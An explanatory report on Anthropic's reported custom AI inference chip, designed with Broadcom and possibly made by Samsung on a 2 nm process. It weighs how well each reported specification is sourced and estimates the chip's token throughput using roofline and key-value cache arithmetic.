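# Anthropic's Reported 1,300 W Custom AI Chip and Samsung's Possible Role in Making It

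## What is a custom AI chip, and who would be involved in this one?

In October 2026, technology sites reported that Samsung, the South Korean electronics company, may manufacture an AI chip for Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude language models. According to Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node*, the American chip company Broadcom is designing the chip. The reported design targets about 4,000 TOPS of INT8 compute at a TDP of 1,300 W, with 192 or 288 GB of HBM3E memory and a first run of around 200,000 chips. Anthropic has confirmed that it plans its own chip, but has not confirmed these figures or Samsung's role.

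### Accelerators, GPUs and custom chips

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, arranged in rectangular tables, called matrices. To process text, a computer turns each token (a word or a fragment of one) into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million weights, and passing one token through it takes about 67 million multiplications and nearly as many additions. A large model has hundreds of matrices, and the computer works through them again for every token it produces.

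An accelerator is a processor for this kind of arithmetic. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip can do many at once. The central processor of an ordinary computer has a modest number of complex cores, which are good at running varied instructions in sequence. An accelerator instead uses much of its area for small multiply-and-add units that run side by side, and much of the rest for supplying them with numbers. Anthropic explains in a job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Accelerator Platform*, that every request to Claude ends up on an accelerator of some kind.

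The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs, from Nvidia and its competitor AMD. GPUs are general-purpose chips, sold to many customers who use them for language models, image generators and weather simulations. The maker has to include features for all of these uses and settle on one balance of memory and arithmetic. A custom chip, or application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), is designed for one customer or one task. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) notes that an off-the-shelf accelerator may have slightly more or less memory than a given model requires, and that a company designing the chip and the model together can remove the mismatch. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are custom chips, although both companies also rent them out.

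Tailoring a chip to a company's models makes the chip less flexible. Software can still change what a custom accelerator computes, but nobody can add arithmetic units or memory connections after it is made. The company therefore has to guess what its models will look like when the chip arrives and for some years afterwards. Anthropic is better placed than most to make that guess because it designs the models too.

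Accelerators are used for both training and inference. In training, thousands of them repeatedly run text through an unfinished model, measure how far off its predictions are and adjust the weights slightly, for weeks or months. In inference, they run the trained model to answer requests. The weights stay fixed, and the model generates its answer one token at a time. Training needs fairly precise numbers because the adjustments are tiny, and very fast links between chips because they have to stay synchronized. Inference can use less precise numbers, and the operator cares mainly about the cost of each answer and how long the user waits.

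In August, two months before any figures appeared, SiliconANGLE wrote that Anthropic's chip would probably be for inference, much like Jalapeño, the accelerator that OpenAI developed with Broadcom. It said inference is often an AI provider's largest infrastructure expense. The figures fit that guess reasonably well, since engineers use INT8 widely for inference and much less for training.

### Reading the specification line

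INT8 is a number format that stores each value as an 8-bit whole number from −128 to 127. Weights are mostly small fractions, so engineers store them with a shared scale factor. With a factor of 0.01, a weight of 0.734 is stored as 73, and the chip treats it as 0.73. This rounding loses some accuracy, but each weight takes up one byte instead of the two in a 16-bit format, so a model with 100 billion weights shrinks from 200 GB to 100 GB. The multiplying circuits can also be smaller and use less energy. The main alternative is floating-point formats of 8 or even 4 bits, which use some of their bits for an exponent and so cover a wider range of values. Choosing which formats to build in is one of the larger decisions in designing this kind of chip. Anthropic (2026) posted a job advertisement for its new chip team in August that gives, as an example of the work, specifying the arithmetic circuits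 and "defending its numeric format strategy against the alternatives".

TOPS stands for trillions of operations per second. A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations, so 4,000 TOPS means 2,000 trillion multiply-and-add steps every second. Designers get the figure by simple arithmetic:

peak operations per second = 2 × number of multiply-and-add units × clock rate

Assuming a clock rate of 2 GHz, a chip would need a million such units to reach 4,000 TOPS. That rate is a maximum, which the chip reaches only if every unit has work in every clock cycle. Real programs fall short, sometimes by a wide margin. The rate is also hard to interpret without the number format, because the same chip typically performs about half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones. Comparing one chip's INT8 rate with another's 16-bit rate can be off by a factor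 of two for this reason alone.

TDP, or thermal design power, is the sustained heat, in watts, that a chip's cooling must be able to remove. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so TDP is also a rough guide to how much power the chip draws under heavy load, though short peaks can exceed it and an idle chip draws far less. At 1,300 W, this chip would give off about as much heat as a small electric room heater, but from a component that fits in the palm of a hand. That would affect the cooling and wiring of the building around it. The figure is for one chip, and the other parts of the server add more heat.

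The arithmetic units can work only on numbers that have reached them, and in the reported chip those numbers would come from HBM3E. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, is a vertical stack of memory dies (thin rectangles of silicon with circuits on them) with connections running up through it. Each stack sits right beside the processor and has about a thousand data lines working in parallel, so the processor can read from HBM many times faster than from the ordinary memory modules in a server. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the processor can read per second. HBM3E is the fifth generation of HBM. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, wrote in December 2025 that Samsung's sixth generation, HBM4, would go into full supply in 2026, so the reported chip would use memory at least one generation behind the newest.

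The two reported capacities, 192 GB and 288 GB, are probably for one layout with a choice of stack height. A common HBM3E stack of eight dies holds 24 GB and one of twelve dies holds 36 GB, so eight stacks would provide 192 GB or 288 GB. Design & Reuse also attaches a condition to the larger figure, "if the design allows". Samsung offers, as ready for production, packages that combine a processor with up to eight HBM stacks. The memory figures are therefore plausible, but they don't confirm the report, since anyone who knows the standard parts could arrive at the same numbers. A chip with 192 GB could hold at most 192 billion INT8 weights, and fewer in practice, because it also has to hold working data for each conversation.

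"2 nm" describes how the foundry would make the processor. It is the name of a process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, not a measured length. Neighbouring transistors in a 2 nm process sit tens of nanometres apart. A company's 2 nm process is newer than its 3 nm process and should fit more transistors in the same area or use less energy for the same work. The label is a poor basis for comparing companies because each one names its own nodes, and two "2 nm" processes can differ in density and speed.

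SF2 is Samsung's 2 nm process, and SF2P is a later, faster version. In both, the gate that switches a transistor on and off wraps all the way around the channel that carries the current. This reduces power leakage (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

### Who does what

A company that wants a custom chip rarely makes it alone. The customer normally sets the architecture, including the number and type of arithmetic units, the amount of memory, and how the chip exchanges data with neighbouring chips. Engineers describe the circuits' behaviour in code, then test that description, first in simulation and later often on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that can imitate others. They put great effort into this testing, called verification, because a fault in finished silicon may mean manufacturing the chip again.

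A design partner turns the description into a layout, which fixes the position of billions of transistors and the wires between them and must follow the rules of one particular manufacturing process. The partner often contributes circuits of its own. The finished layout then goes to a foundry, which is a company, or a division of one, that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. The industry calls this step tape-out. The foundry builds up the circuits layer by layer on a round silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into dies.

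A bare die must be packaged before it can be used. Packaging protects the die and connects it to its memory and the circuit board. Accelerators with HBM usually use 2.5D packaging, in which the processor and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring that carries data between them. Samsung calls its version I-Cube. HardverFokusz.hu's *Samsung 2nm-es chippel erősít az Anthropic* (2026), a Hungarian news item from 8 October, gives the same main figures as Design & Reuse and adds that the chip would use I-Cube packaging and that production would take place in South Korea. Samsung also lets its foundry customers use outside packaging firms, though, such as Amkor.

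Google's TPU is an example of this arrangement. In Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*, Luke James describes Google as the owner of the architecture and the software. Broadcom converts the architecture into a layout that a foundry can manufacture, and supplies the high-speed data links, power management and packaging. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the dies. Broadcom does the same kind of work on OpenAI's chips. The reported chip would follow the TPU's pattern, with Anthropic in Google's role and Samsung in TSMC's.

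Anthropic would be the customer. In August 2026 it confirmed that it was building an in-house team to design custom chips together with its models. Reuters' *Anthropic to build in house chip design team for Claude hire engineers* noted that the company gave no timeline and did not say who would manufacture the chips. Anthropic's advertisement from the same month suggests that the new team would write specifications and produce the early, code-like stages of the design, then hand releases to an unnamed "ASIC partner" at regular intervals.

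If the October reports are right, that partner would be Broadcom. In *Samsung Elec wins $200 billion Broadcom AI chip partnership, boosting foundry push*, Heekyong Yang of Reuters counts Broadcom among the world's leading designers of custom AI chips. Design & Reuse credits Broadcom with the chip's "design and implementation", a larger share of the work than Anthropic's advertisement suggests. The difference may just be loose wording, since customers and design partners divide the work in different ways.

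Samsung would be the foundry, and could well do more. It makes HBM as well as processors and has its own packaging business, so it could in principle supply every major part of the finished component. The Information, a technology news site, had already reported in the summer that Anthropic was talking to Samsung about manufacturing. Liu, in *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, described the chip work at that point as early-stage. Samsung also supplies HBM to Broadcom, according to TrendForce, which cited the Korean outlet Chosun Biz. In July 2026 the two companies agreed to cooperate more widely on memory, manufacturing and packaging. Capacity's *Samsung advances Broadcom chip partnership to fuel infrastructure push* (2026) identifies that agreement as a memorandum of understanding, which usually records intentions rather than firm orders.

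For now Anthropic runs Claude entirely on chips that other companies design. In April Anthropic (2026) listed Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and said the mix lets it match each workload to the chip that suits it best. In July James (2026) reported in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* that Anthropic was already using AMD's MI355X as well. TNW's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude* calls a chip of Anthropic's own a fifth option. Anthropic would decide what that chip is for and who gets to use it, but it would not have the complete control TNW describes, because it would still depend on a design partner to finish the layout and on a foundry to deliver working dies. It would also have more software to write, because each kind of accelerator needs its own programs and fails in its own ways, and the supplier of a GPU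 or a TPU has already done a good part of that work.

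## What has been reported, and how reliable is it?

Anthropic has confirmed that it plans a chip, but the evidence for the other claims is weaker. A journalist reported the talks with Samsung, citing three people with direct knowledge of the project. The report of a contract originated with one South Korean outlet and unnamed industry insiders. The specifications, including the 1,300 W rating, appeared on technology sites in October 2026, and searches in English, Korean and Chinese found no earlier source for them.

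### From April to August

Reuters first reported in April 2026 that Anthropic was considering its own chips to address the shortage of accelerators, according to TechNews' *Anthropic 自研晶片有譜？* (2026), a Taiwanese news item from July. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic被曝与三星洽谈自研AI芯片，大模型战争深入供应链* (2026), from a Chinese business site, says that Anthropic had no fixed design in April and might still have dropped the plan and kept buying chips.

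Samsung became part of the story when it invested in Anthropic's Series H funding round, which closed on 28 May. The round raised $65 billion and valued Anthropic at $965 billion. SK hynix and Micron, the two other large makers of AI memory, also invested. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that working with these companies would help it expand its computing resources, and it mentioned "logic chips", which process data rather than store it. Of the three, only Samsung has a foundry, so South Korean commentators read the phrase as a hint that it might make Anthropic's chips. A day later, The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Foundry Likely to Win Anthropic "Claude AI Chip" Orders* called it "highly likely" that Samsung would manufacture the chips behind Claude.

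Two words are weak evidence for this, because Samsung could supply Anthropic with logic chips without making an Anthropic design. It could, for example, make part of an accelerator that Anthropic gets from another company. SamMobile (2026), a site that follows Samsung, wrote on 4 July that Samsung might make part of Google's next TPU on its 2 nm process, and Anthropic is a heavy user of TPUs. Rohail Saleem of the hardware site Wccftech called Anthropic's comments tenuous and advised readers to be sceptical. Days earlier, South Korean media had been just as excited about a deal between Samsung and the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek. MediaTek's chief executive then rejected those reports and reaffirmed TSMC as the company's long-term partner.

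Qianer Liu of The Information published the best-sourced account of the Samsung talks on 2 July, citing three people with direct knowledge of the project. Liu was careful to write "if" Anthropic goes ahead. Other outlets summarized the article within hours. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly in talks with Samsung to manufacture custom AI chip* (2026) adds that Anthropic had not yet decided which workloads the chip would run or how fast it would be. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip*, wrote that the company had not committed to a design. 虎嗅网, which got the story from The Information via TechCrunch, lists how the chip would fit into a server as another open question.

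According to TrendForce, Anthropic told Bloomberg that Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs would remain the foundation of its computing strategy, and declined to comment on a chip of its own. Anthropic was apparently speaking to other companies besides Samsung. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic进入定制AI芯片研发阶段，三星、微软等成为潜在合作伙伴* (2026) also names Microsoft and Fractile, a British chip start-up. Talks with Samsung do not always lead to an order. The same article reports that Samsung had earlier discussed a custom chip with OpenAI, and that this project had stalled by the start of June.

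Less than two weeks after Liu's article, the press was reporting that the talks had led to a contract. On 14 July, SamMobile (2026) noted that reports a few days earlier had said Samsung "could win" the work, and that a new report from the South Korean outlet NewsWorks Korea said Samsung had secured it. The chip would use Samsung's 2 nm process and its advanced packaging. Zafar (2026), in *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer*, reported much the same on Wccftech, where Saleem had urged scepticism in May. The fullest retelling, *三星晶圆代工拿下Anthropic自研AI芯片制造订单，采用2nm工艺* (钟, 2026), appeared on the Chinese site IT168. It describes NewsWorks' sources as industry insiders and says Samsung's foundry division had decided to take the order.

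"Industry insiders" is a much looser description than "three people with direct knowledge of the project", and could cover a Samsung manager, a supplier's salesman or a stock analyst. The coverage may also use the word "order" loosely. 钟 puts Samsung's backlog of 2 nm orders at nearly 50 trillion won, including Anthropic's chip and Google's TPU, but says one paragraph earlier that Google is still considering whether to give Samsung part of its TPU production. Anthropic's inclusion in the backlog therefore doesn't prove that it has signed a contract.

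On 5 August an Anthropic spokesperson finally confirmed the chip plan to Business Insider, but named no manufacturer. *Anthropic bets on in-house chips, reshaping ASIC orders* (Liu, 2026; this is Jay Liu of the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, not Qianer Liu) gives the same date. Two days later, more than three weeks after NewsWorks reported a contract, Tom's Hardware still attributed Samsung's role to other people's reports. The full headline of *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) calls Samsung the "reported" manufacturing partner.

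### Where the October figures came from

The earliest report with the specifications is a Turkish article published by DonanımHaber on 7 October, *Samsung, Anthropic'in 1.300 W'lık yapay zeka çipini üretebilir*. It gives the now familiar speed and power rating and up to 288 GB of HBM3E, and names Samsung as the manufacturer, using a 2 nm process. The Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu followed at 8:20 the next morning, presenting the figures as fact without citing a source. On 12 October, Design & Reuse, an online directory for chip designers, posted the paragraph that most English-speaking readers have probably seen.

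Design & Reuse reprinted that paragraph from the opening of an article by TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, and linked to the rest. The paragraph attributes the news to "the latest report" without identifying the report's publisher, author or sources. 12 October is the date Design & Reuse posted the reprint, so TechPowerUp's article may well be older than the Turkish and Hungarian items.

Some details suggest that these items share a single origin. TechPowerUp says Broadcom is handling the chip's "design and implementation", and HardverFokusz.hu names the same two tasks in Hungarian. This is an odd way to describe a design partner's job, and two writers are unlikely to have chosen it independently. Both also describe the 200,000 chips as an initial run. The memory figure seems to be one claim that lost its qualification as it was repeated. TechPowerUp says the 288 GB depends on the design,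 but HardverFokusz.hu omits that condition. The short summary at the top of the Turkish item says only that the chip could have 288 GB.

Besides the I-Cube packaging and the South Korean production, HardverFokusz.hu mentions "Low-NA EUV" lithography. EUV lithography uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a chip, and low-NA machines are already standard for advanced processors, so a reader could infer this detail from "2 nm". The packaging and the location are more specific. They may come from a longer version of the same report, since the item also covers Samsung's new factory in Taylor, Texas, and its packaging work with Qualcomm, as a general article about Samsung's foundry business might. The Hungarian editors could equally have combined two stories.

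The claims can be traced only as far as an unnamed "latest report", which might have been a South Korean newspaper article, a note from a securities firm or a post by someone who follows the supply chain. The details (order size, packaging and place of production) are consistent with a source at a supplier, but an analyst could also have estimated all of them.

Sites that copy one report will agree whether it is right or wrong, so three sites giving the same numbers do not count as three confirmations. Independent reporting usually adds something, such as a slightly different figure, a new detail from a second source or a refusal to comment. A newsroom that had obtained these figures itself would normally have asked Anthropic, Samsung or Broadcom about them, but neither the Hungarian item nor TechPowerUp's paragraph mentions any attempt to do so.

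TechPowerUp's paragraph also mixes the news with the writer's own interpretation. The writer calls 200,000 a low volume, because companies usually order custom chips by the million, and suggests that Anthropic is "likely evaluating the project's viability". That is a reasonable guess about why a first run would be small, but it did not come from Anthropic, and readers of a summary could easily mistake it for part of the leak.

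### Where the accounts conflict

In July, NewsWorks reported that Samsung had won the contract. In October, TechPowerUp wrote that Samsung "may be on the verge" of securing it. These reports can't both be right if they mean the same thing by "contract". Samsung may have agreed to take the work in July and still been negotiating volume and price in October, since large orders tend to go through several stages of commitment. NewsWorks may also have reported the deal too early, or been wrong. The October wording makes a signed contract in July less likely, and nobody who reported one appears to have seen a document.

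Headlines add to the confusion because they are often firmer than the text below them. The reprinted paragraph is headlined "Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node", but its first sentence uses "may". TechNews' *台積電產能滿載效應浮現，三星傳搶下 Anthropic AI 晶片代工* (2026), from 15 July, describes Samsung as reportedly snatching the order in the headline but as hoping to obtain it in the text. DonanımHaber's headline is more cautious than its summary, with Samsung possibly making the chip in the headline and definitely making it in the summary. A reader who relied on the firmest phrase in each item would conclude that the deal was settled in mid-July and again in October.

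The reported specifications are hard to reconcile with the project's timeline. In early July, Anthropic had reportedly not decided what the chip would do or how fast it would be. According to 钟, The Information described the project as not yet having reached detailed design. In August, Anthropic was still advertising for an engineer whose job would include deciding which number formats the chip should support. Yet by early October, reports gave an INT8 rate, a power rating, a memory type and a production volume.

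The October figures could still be genuine, because three months is enough time to set targets for speed, power and memory, especially if an experienced design partner proposes them. Chip designers set these targets near the start, since the size of the chip, the package and the cooling all depend on them, and TechPowerUp uses the word "targeting". Finishing a chip takes longer. OpenAI and Broadcom needed nine months to design Jalapeño, even though they used AI to automate some of the manual work, according to SiliconANGLE, and 虎嗅网 calls that the shortest known development time for an advanced high-performance chip. If the October figures are genuine, they are intentions or estimates that nobody had measured on working silicon, and they could change before tape-out.

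The July and October accounts also differ on where Samsung would make the chip and what memory it would use. 钟 cites industry analysts who thought Anthropic might have chosen Samsung because its Taylor factory should reach mass production in 2027 and it could bundle manufacturing with packaging and HBM4. HardverFokusz.hu reports that production would be in South Korea, and all three October items report HBM3E, an older memory. The analysts were explaining a deal they had read about and may have known nothing of its terms, so the conflict is only weak evidence against either version. It does show that much of the July coverage was commentary, with very little detail about the chip.

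### Mistakes in the coverage

Some reports misstate the May funding round. SamMobile wrote that Samsung had invested $65 billion in Anthropic, but that was the total raised from many investors, including Samsung. The error matters because a $65 billion stake would amount to almost 7% of Anthropic at the round's valuation, and would make a foundry contract look like a natural result of ownership. 虎嗅网 put the whole round at $6.5 billion. A dropped zero could explain this, since Chinese counts large sums in units of 100 million, and $65 billion is 650 of them. The article also calls the round record-breaking, which a $6.5 billion round would not have been.

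The date of The Information's report has also been misreported. SiliconANGLE's August article puts it in early June, but links to SiliconANGLE's own summary from 2 July. Qianer Liu's text fits the later date because it refers to OpenAI unveiling Jalapeño "last month", and OpenAI did so on 24 June. The June date makes it seem that news of Anthropic's talks came out before OpenAI's announcement, when it came out about a week after.

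### How well supported is each claim?

The table below separates claims that Anthropic has confirmed, claims that journalists have attributed to unnamed sources, and claims with no traceable source. No claim about the chip is attributed to a named person.

| Claim | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic plans its own chip and is building a design team | Company confirmation | Anthropic spokesperson, 5 August |
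| Anthropic held talks with Samsung | Unnamed sources | Qianer Liu: three people with direct knowledge |
| Samsung has won the contract | Unnamed sources, one outlet | NewsWorks Korea, as retold by 钟 and SamMobile; TechPowerUp's later wording is weaker |
| Samsung would use a 2 nm process | Unnamed sources | In reports since early July; the specific process, SF2, only from October |
| Broadcom designs the chip | Untraced | TechPowerUp and HardverFokusz.hu |
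| 4,000 TOPS of INT8 compute | Untraced | All three October items |
| TDP of 1,300 W | Untraced | All three October items |
| 192 or 288 GB of HBM3E | Untraced | TechPowerUp and HardverFokusz.hu; DonanımHaber mentions 288 GB |
| First run of about 200,000 chips | Untraced | TechPowerUp and HardverFokusz.hu |
| I-Cube packaging, production in South Korea | Untraced | HardverFokusz.hu alone |

These grades describe sourcing, and a poorly sourced claim can still be true. The talks with Samsung very probably took place. Liu had three direct sources close to the project, which is about as strong as evidence of private negotiations usually gets. Anthropic later confirmed that it was working on a chip, but this only modestly supports the claim about Samsung, because Reuters had already reported Anthropic's interest in April and a well-informed outsider could have guessed the rest.

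Whether there was a contract is harder to judge. Samsung had the factory, the memory and a stake in Anthropic, which makes a deal plausible. But people had been speculating from these same facts since May, and could have inferred a deal that did not exist. The two companies had probably moved some way beyond first talks by October, but it is unclear whether there was a binding order.

Broadcom's reported role has a similar weakness, because Broadcom was the obvious name to guess: it already supplied Anthropic with TPUs. According to The Next Web's *Samsung signs a $200 billion chip deal with Broadcom*, Samsung's July memorandum with Broadcom extends to 2 nm manufacturing for Broadcom's AI accelerators. The mention of Broadcom therefore doesn't help distinguish an accurate leak from an invention by someone who follows the industry. Anthropic's plan for an in-house team does not rule Broadcom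 out.

The power rating and the INT8 rate are slightly more credible than the production volume. Both appear in all three October items, and the design team needs such targets early. A company can decide on a first run of 200,000 chips much later and change the number without altering the design. The memory capacity was open even in TechPowerUp's version. However, none of these figures is better sourced than the others, and they are probably either all right or all wrong, since they seem to come from one report.

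Anthropic, Samsung and Broadcom have made no known statement about the October figures, although the technology press could easily have missed a remark on an earnings call. Their silence is weak evidence for or against the figures, because foundries seldom discuss a customer's unreleased product and Anthropic declined to talk about its chip in July, a month before it confirmed the plan.

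## How fast could the chip run a large language model?

If the October figures are right, one chip running a model with 100 billion INT8 weights could generate about 80 tokens per second for a single user. This assumes a memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s, because none of the reports gives a figure. Serving many users at once, the chip could generate at most about 20,000 tokens per second in total under ideal conditions, and long conversations would keep it far below that.

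### Reading the prompt and generating the answer

A language model first reads the prompt, a phase called prefill, and then generates the answer, a phase called decode. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can process its tokens together, fetching each weight from memory once and using it for all of them. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as inherently parallel and often limited by arithmetic speed.

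Generation is different because each new token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to fetch the weights again for every token. It does only one multiplication and one addition for each one-byte weight, so the arithmetic units finish almost immediately and sit idle until more data arrives.

A model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion operations per token. A prompt of 10,000 tokens therefore takes 2,000 trillion operations, or half a second at 4,000 TOPS. Fetching the weights takes only 12.5 milliseconds (ms) at 8 TB/s, so the speed of the arithmetic limits how fast the chip can process the prompt. When the chip generates a single token, the arithmetic takes 0.05 ms and fetching the weights still takes 12.5 ms, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

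Ma and Patterson write that operators often run the two phases on different servers. For its V3 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek assigns ten times as many machines to generation as to prompt reading, according to *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia's research group. Anthropic could likewise use its chip for just one phase, though no report specifies one.

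### The roofline rule and batching

Engineers estimate which limit applies with the roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline*, introduced for ordinary processors. It has one formula:

attainable operations per second = the lesser of (peak compute) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte fetched)

On a graph, the memory limit is a sloping line and the compute limit is a flat one, forming a roof shape. They meet at the ridge point, the minimum number of operations per byte a program needs to keep the arithmetic units busy. Adding arithmetic units doesn't speed up a program that does fewer. Williams and colleagues compared two AMD processors with the same memory bandwidth, but the newer one had slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic speed. Its ridge point was 4.4 operations per byte, compared with 1.0 for the older chip, so a program that did only one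 operation per byte ran no faster on it.

For the reported chip, 4,000 trillion operations per second divided by 8 trillion bytes per second gives a ridge point of 500 operations per byte. Generating text for one user takes about two operations per byte, so the chip could use only about 16 of its 4,000 TOPS.

The main remedy is batching, in which the chip generates the next token for many conversations in one pass and uses each weight it fetches for all of them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites this reuse as the reason operators who want high total output batch aggressively. Each conversation adds two operations per weight, so a batch of 250 conversations reaches the ridge point of 500.

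### How fast is the memory likely to be?

The bandwidth depends mainly on the number of memory stacks, and the reported capacities suggest eight. Ma and Patterson list a maximum of 9.8 gigabits per second for each of the 1,024 data lines in an HBM3E stack, or 1,254 GB/s per stack. Eight stacks at that speed would provide about 10 TB/s.

Chips often run their memory below its maximum bandwidth. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) gives 7.37 TB/s for Google's TPU v7, which has 192 GB of HBM. The assumed 8 TB/s is realistic for an eight-stack design, since each stack would run at 1 TB/s, about 80% of its maximum.

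The number of stacks is an inference, though. HBM3E also comes in stacks of 16 dies, which can hold 48 GB each. Four of those would provide 192 GB, and six would provide 288 GB. A four-stack chip running at the same speed per stack would have 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth and serve a single user half as fast.

### An example with 100 GB of weights

At 8 TB/s, one pass over 100 GB of weights takes 12.5 ms, so the chip can make 80 passes, or steps, per second. Each step produces one token for every conversation in the batch. The table shows ideal speeds, calculated from only the time needed to fetch the weights and multiply by them.

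| Conversations in the batch | Operations per byte | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12.5 ms | 80 | 80 |
| 50 | 100 | 12.5 ms | 80 | 4,000 |
| 250 | 500 | 12.5 ms | 80 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 25 ms | 40 | 20,000 |

In this idealized case, adding users doesn't slow anyone down until the batch reaches 250. Beyond that, arithmetic limits the chip, so adding users slows everyone down without raising the total tokens per second. The ceiling of 20,000 tokens per second is 4,000 trillion operations per second divided by 200 billion operations per token, so it does not depend on the bandwidth. With 10 TB/s, a single user would get 100 tokens per second and the chip would reach its ceiling at a batch of 200.

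Eighty tokens per second is faster than most people read, but a model that reasons at length may generate 10,000 tokens before answering, which would take about two minutes. Operators can speed this up with speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. The gain depends on how often the predictions are right.

Large batches make each token cheaper because many users share the cost of each pass. In a July DIGITIMES analysis, *Anthropic's reported chip plans with Samsung could ease inference costs*, Liu (2026) interpreted the project as an attempt to make inference cheaper, not to reach the highest performance. If so, the chip's total speed across all users matters more than its speed for one user.

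### The key-value cache and the two memory options

The chip also has to store and read data about each conversation. In every layer, the model compares the current token with all the earlier ones, a step called attention. It uses two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, which determines how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds the information it contributes. These lists do not change once computed, so the chip keeps them in memory, in what is called the key-value (KV) cache, instead of recomputing them at every step.

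Its size follows from the model's design:

cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The formula multiplies by 2 because each head stores both a key and a value for every token. Heads are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) uses this formula for several small models. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each, so its keys and values take up about 0.13 MB per token in a 16-bit format.

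Larger models need more memory for the cache. Davies and colleagues calculate that in Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, the cache for one user with a context of 64,000 tokens takes up 15.75 GB. For 32 such users, it takes up 504 GB, more than the weights.

Suppose the 100 GB model has 80 layers and eight key-value heads of 128 numbers, with each number stored in one byte. Its cache takes about 0.16 MB per token, or 1.3 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. The weights leave 92 GB for the cache in the smaller memory option and 188 GB in the larger one. In the next table, 8,000-token conversations fill that space, and the bandwidth is still 8 TB/s.

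| | 192 GB | 288 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Left for the cache | 92 GB | 188 GB |
| Conversations that fit | 70 | 143 |
| Time per step | 24 ms | 36 ms |
| Tokens per second for each user | 42 | 28 |
| Tokens per second in total | about 2,900 | about 4,000 |

Neither option comes close to the batch of 250, which would need about 330 GB of cache. Batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache read per conversation, because each conversation has its own cache. *GQLA* (2026) puts standard attention at about one operation per byte during generation, compared with a ridge point of about 295 operations per byte for Nvidia's H800. A chip whose memory is full has to read nearly all of that memory at every step, so the total speed in this example is at most a fifth of the ceiling.

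The larger option holds twice as many conversations but generates only about 36% more tokens, because taller memory stacks add capacity but not bandwidth. Each user therefore waits longer for an answer. Running 70 conversations on either version would avoid the longer wait, since both would then be equally fast. The extra memory is more useful for long contexts, such as when a coding agent works through many files. At 100,000 tokens per conversation, the smaller version would hold five conversations and generate about 220 tokens per second in total, while the larger would hold eleven and generate about 310.

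These numbers depend heavily on the model. Designers can shrink the cache by having several attention heads share one set of keys and values, as Llama 3.1 8B already does, or by limiting some layers to recent tokens. Anthropic does not publish these details for Claude.

The arithmetic units would still be useful with a small cache. If 7,500 of a conversation's 8,000 tokens are the prompt, processing them takes 0.375 seconds of the chip's time at full speed. Generating the other 500 takes about 0.17 seconds, counting only this conversation's share of each step on the 192 GB version. The TOPS figure may therefore matter more than the bandwidth for long prompts with short answers, unless the chip can reuse a cache saved from an earlier request.

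### How much speed is lost in practice

The estimates so far assume the memory always delivers its full bandwidth. Chen measured how close four Nvidia GPUs come to this when generating text for one user. With a 7-billion-weight model and a context of 2,048 tokens, the slow L4 reached about 81% of the speed its bandwidth allows, but the much faster H100 reached only 27%.

Part of the loss came from the time the central processor takes to start each of the many small programs that make up a step. This time is significant on a fast GPU because the programs finish so quickly. When Chen recorded the whole sequence once and replayed it, the H100 ran 1.26 times as fast as before, and the L4 only 1.03 times.

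If the reported chip used only 27% of its bandwidth, it would generate about 22 tokens per second for one user instead of 80. That estimate is probably too low for a 100 GB model, because each step takes longer and the fixed startup time is a smaller share of it. Even so, the chip's speed would depend heavily on software.

Many recent models add another difficulty because they use a mixture-of-experts design. Most of their weights belong to separate blocks, called experts, and each token uses only a few experts. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for any one token. This helps a single user because the chip fetches only the experts needed for each token.

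A mixture-of-experts design makes batching less effective, however, because different conversations need different experts. DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so on average each expert handles one thirty-second of the batch. Yuan and Long therefore assume that the batch must be 32 times as large to keep the arithmetic units busy. For the reported chip, that would raise the batch from 250 conversations to 8,000.

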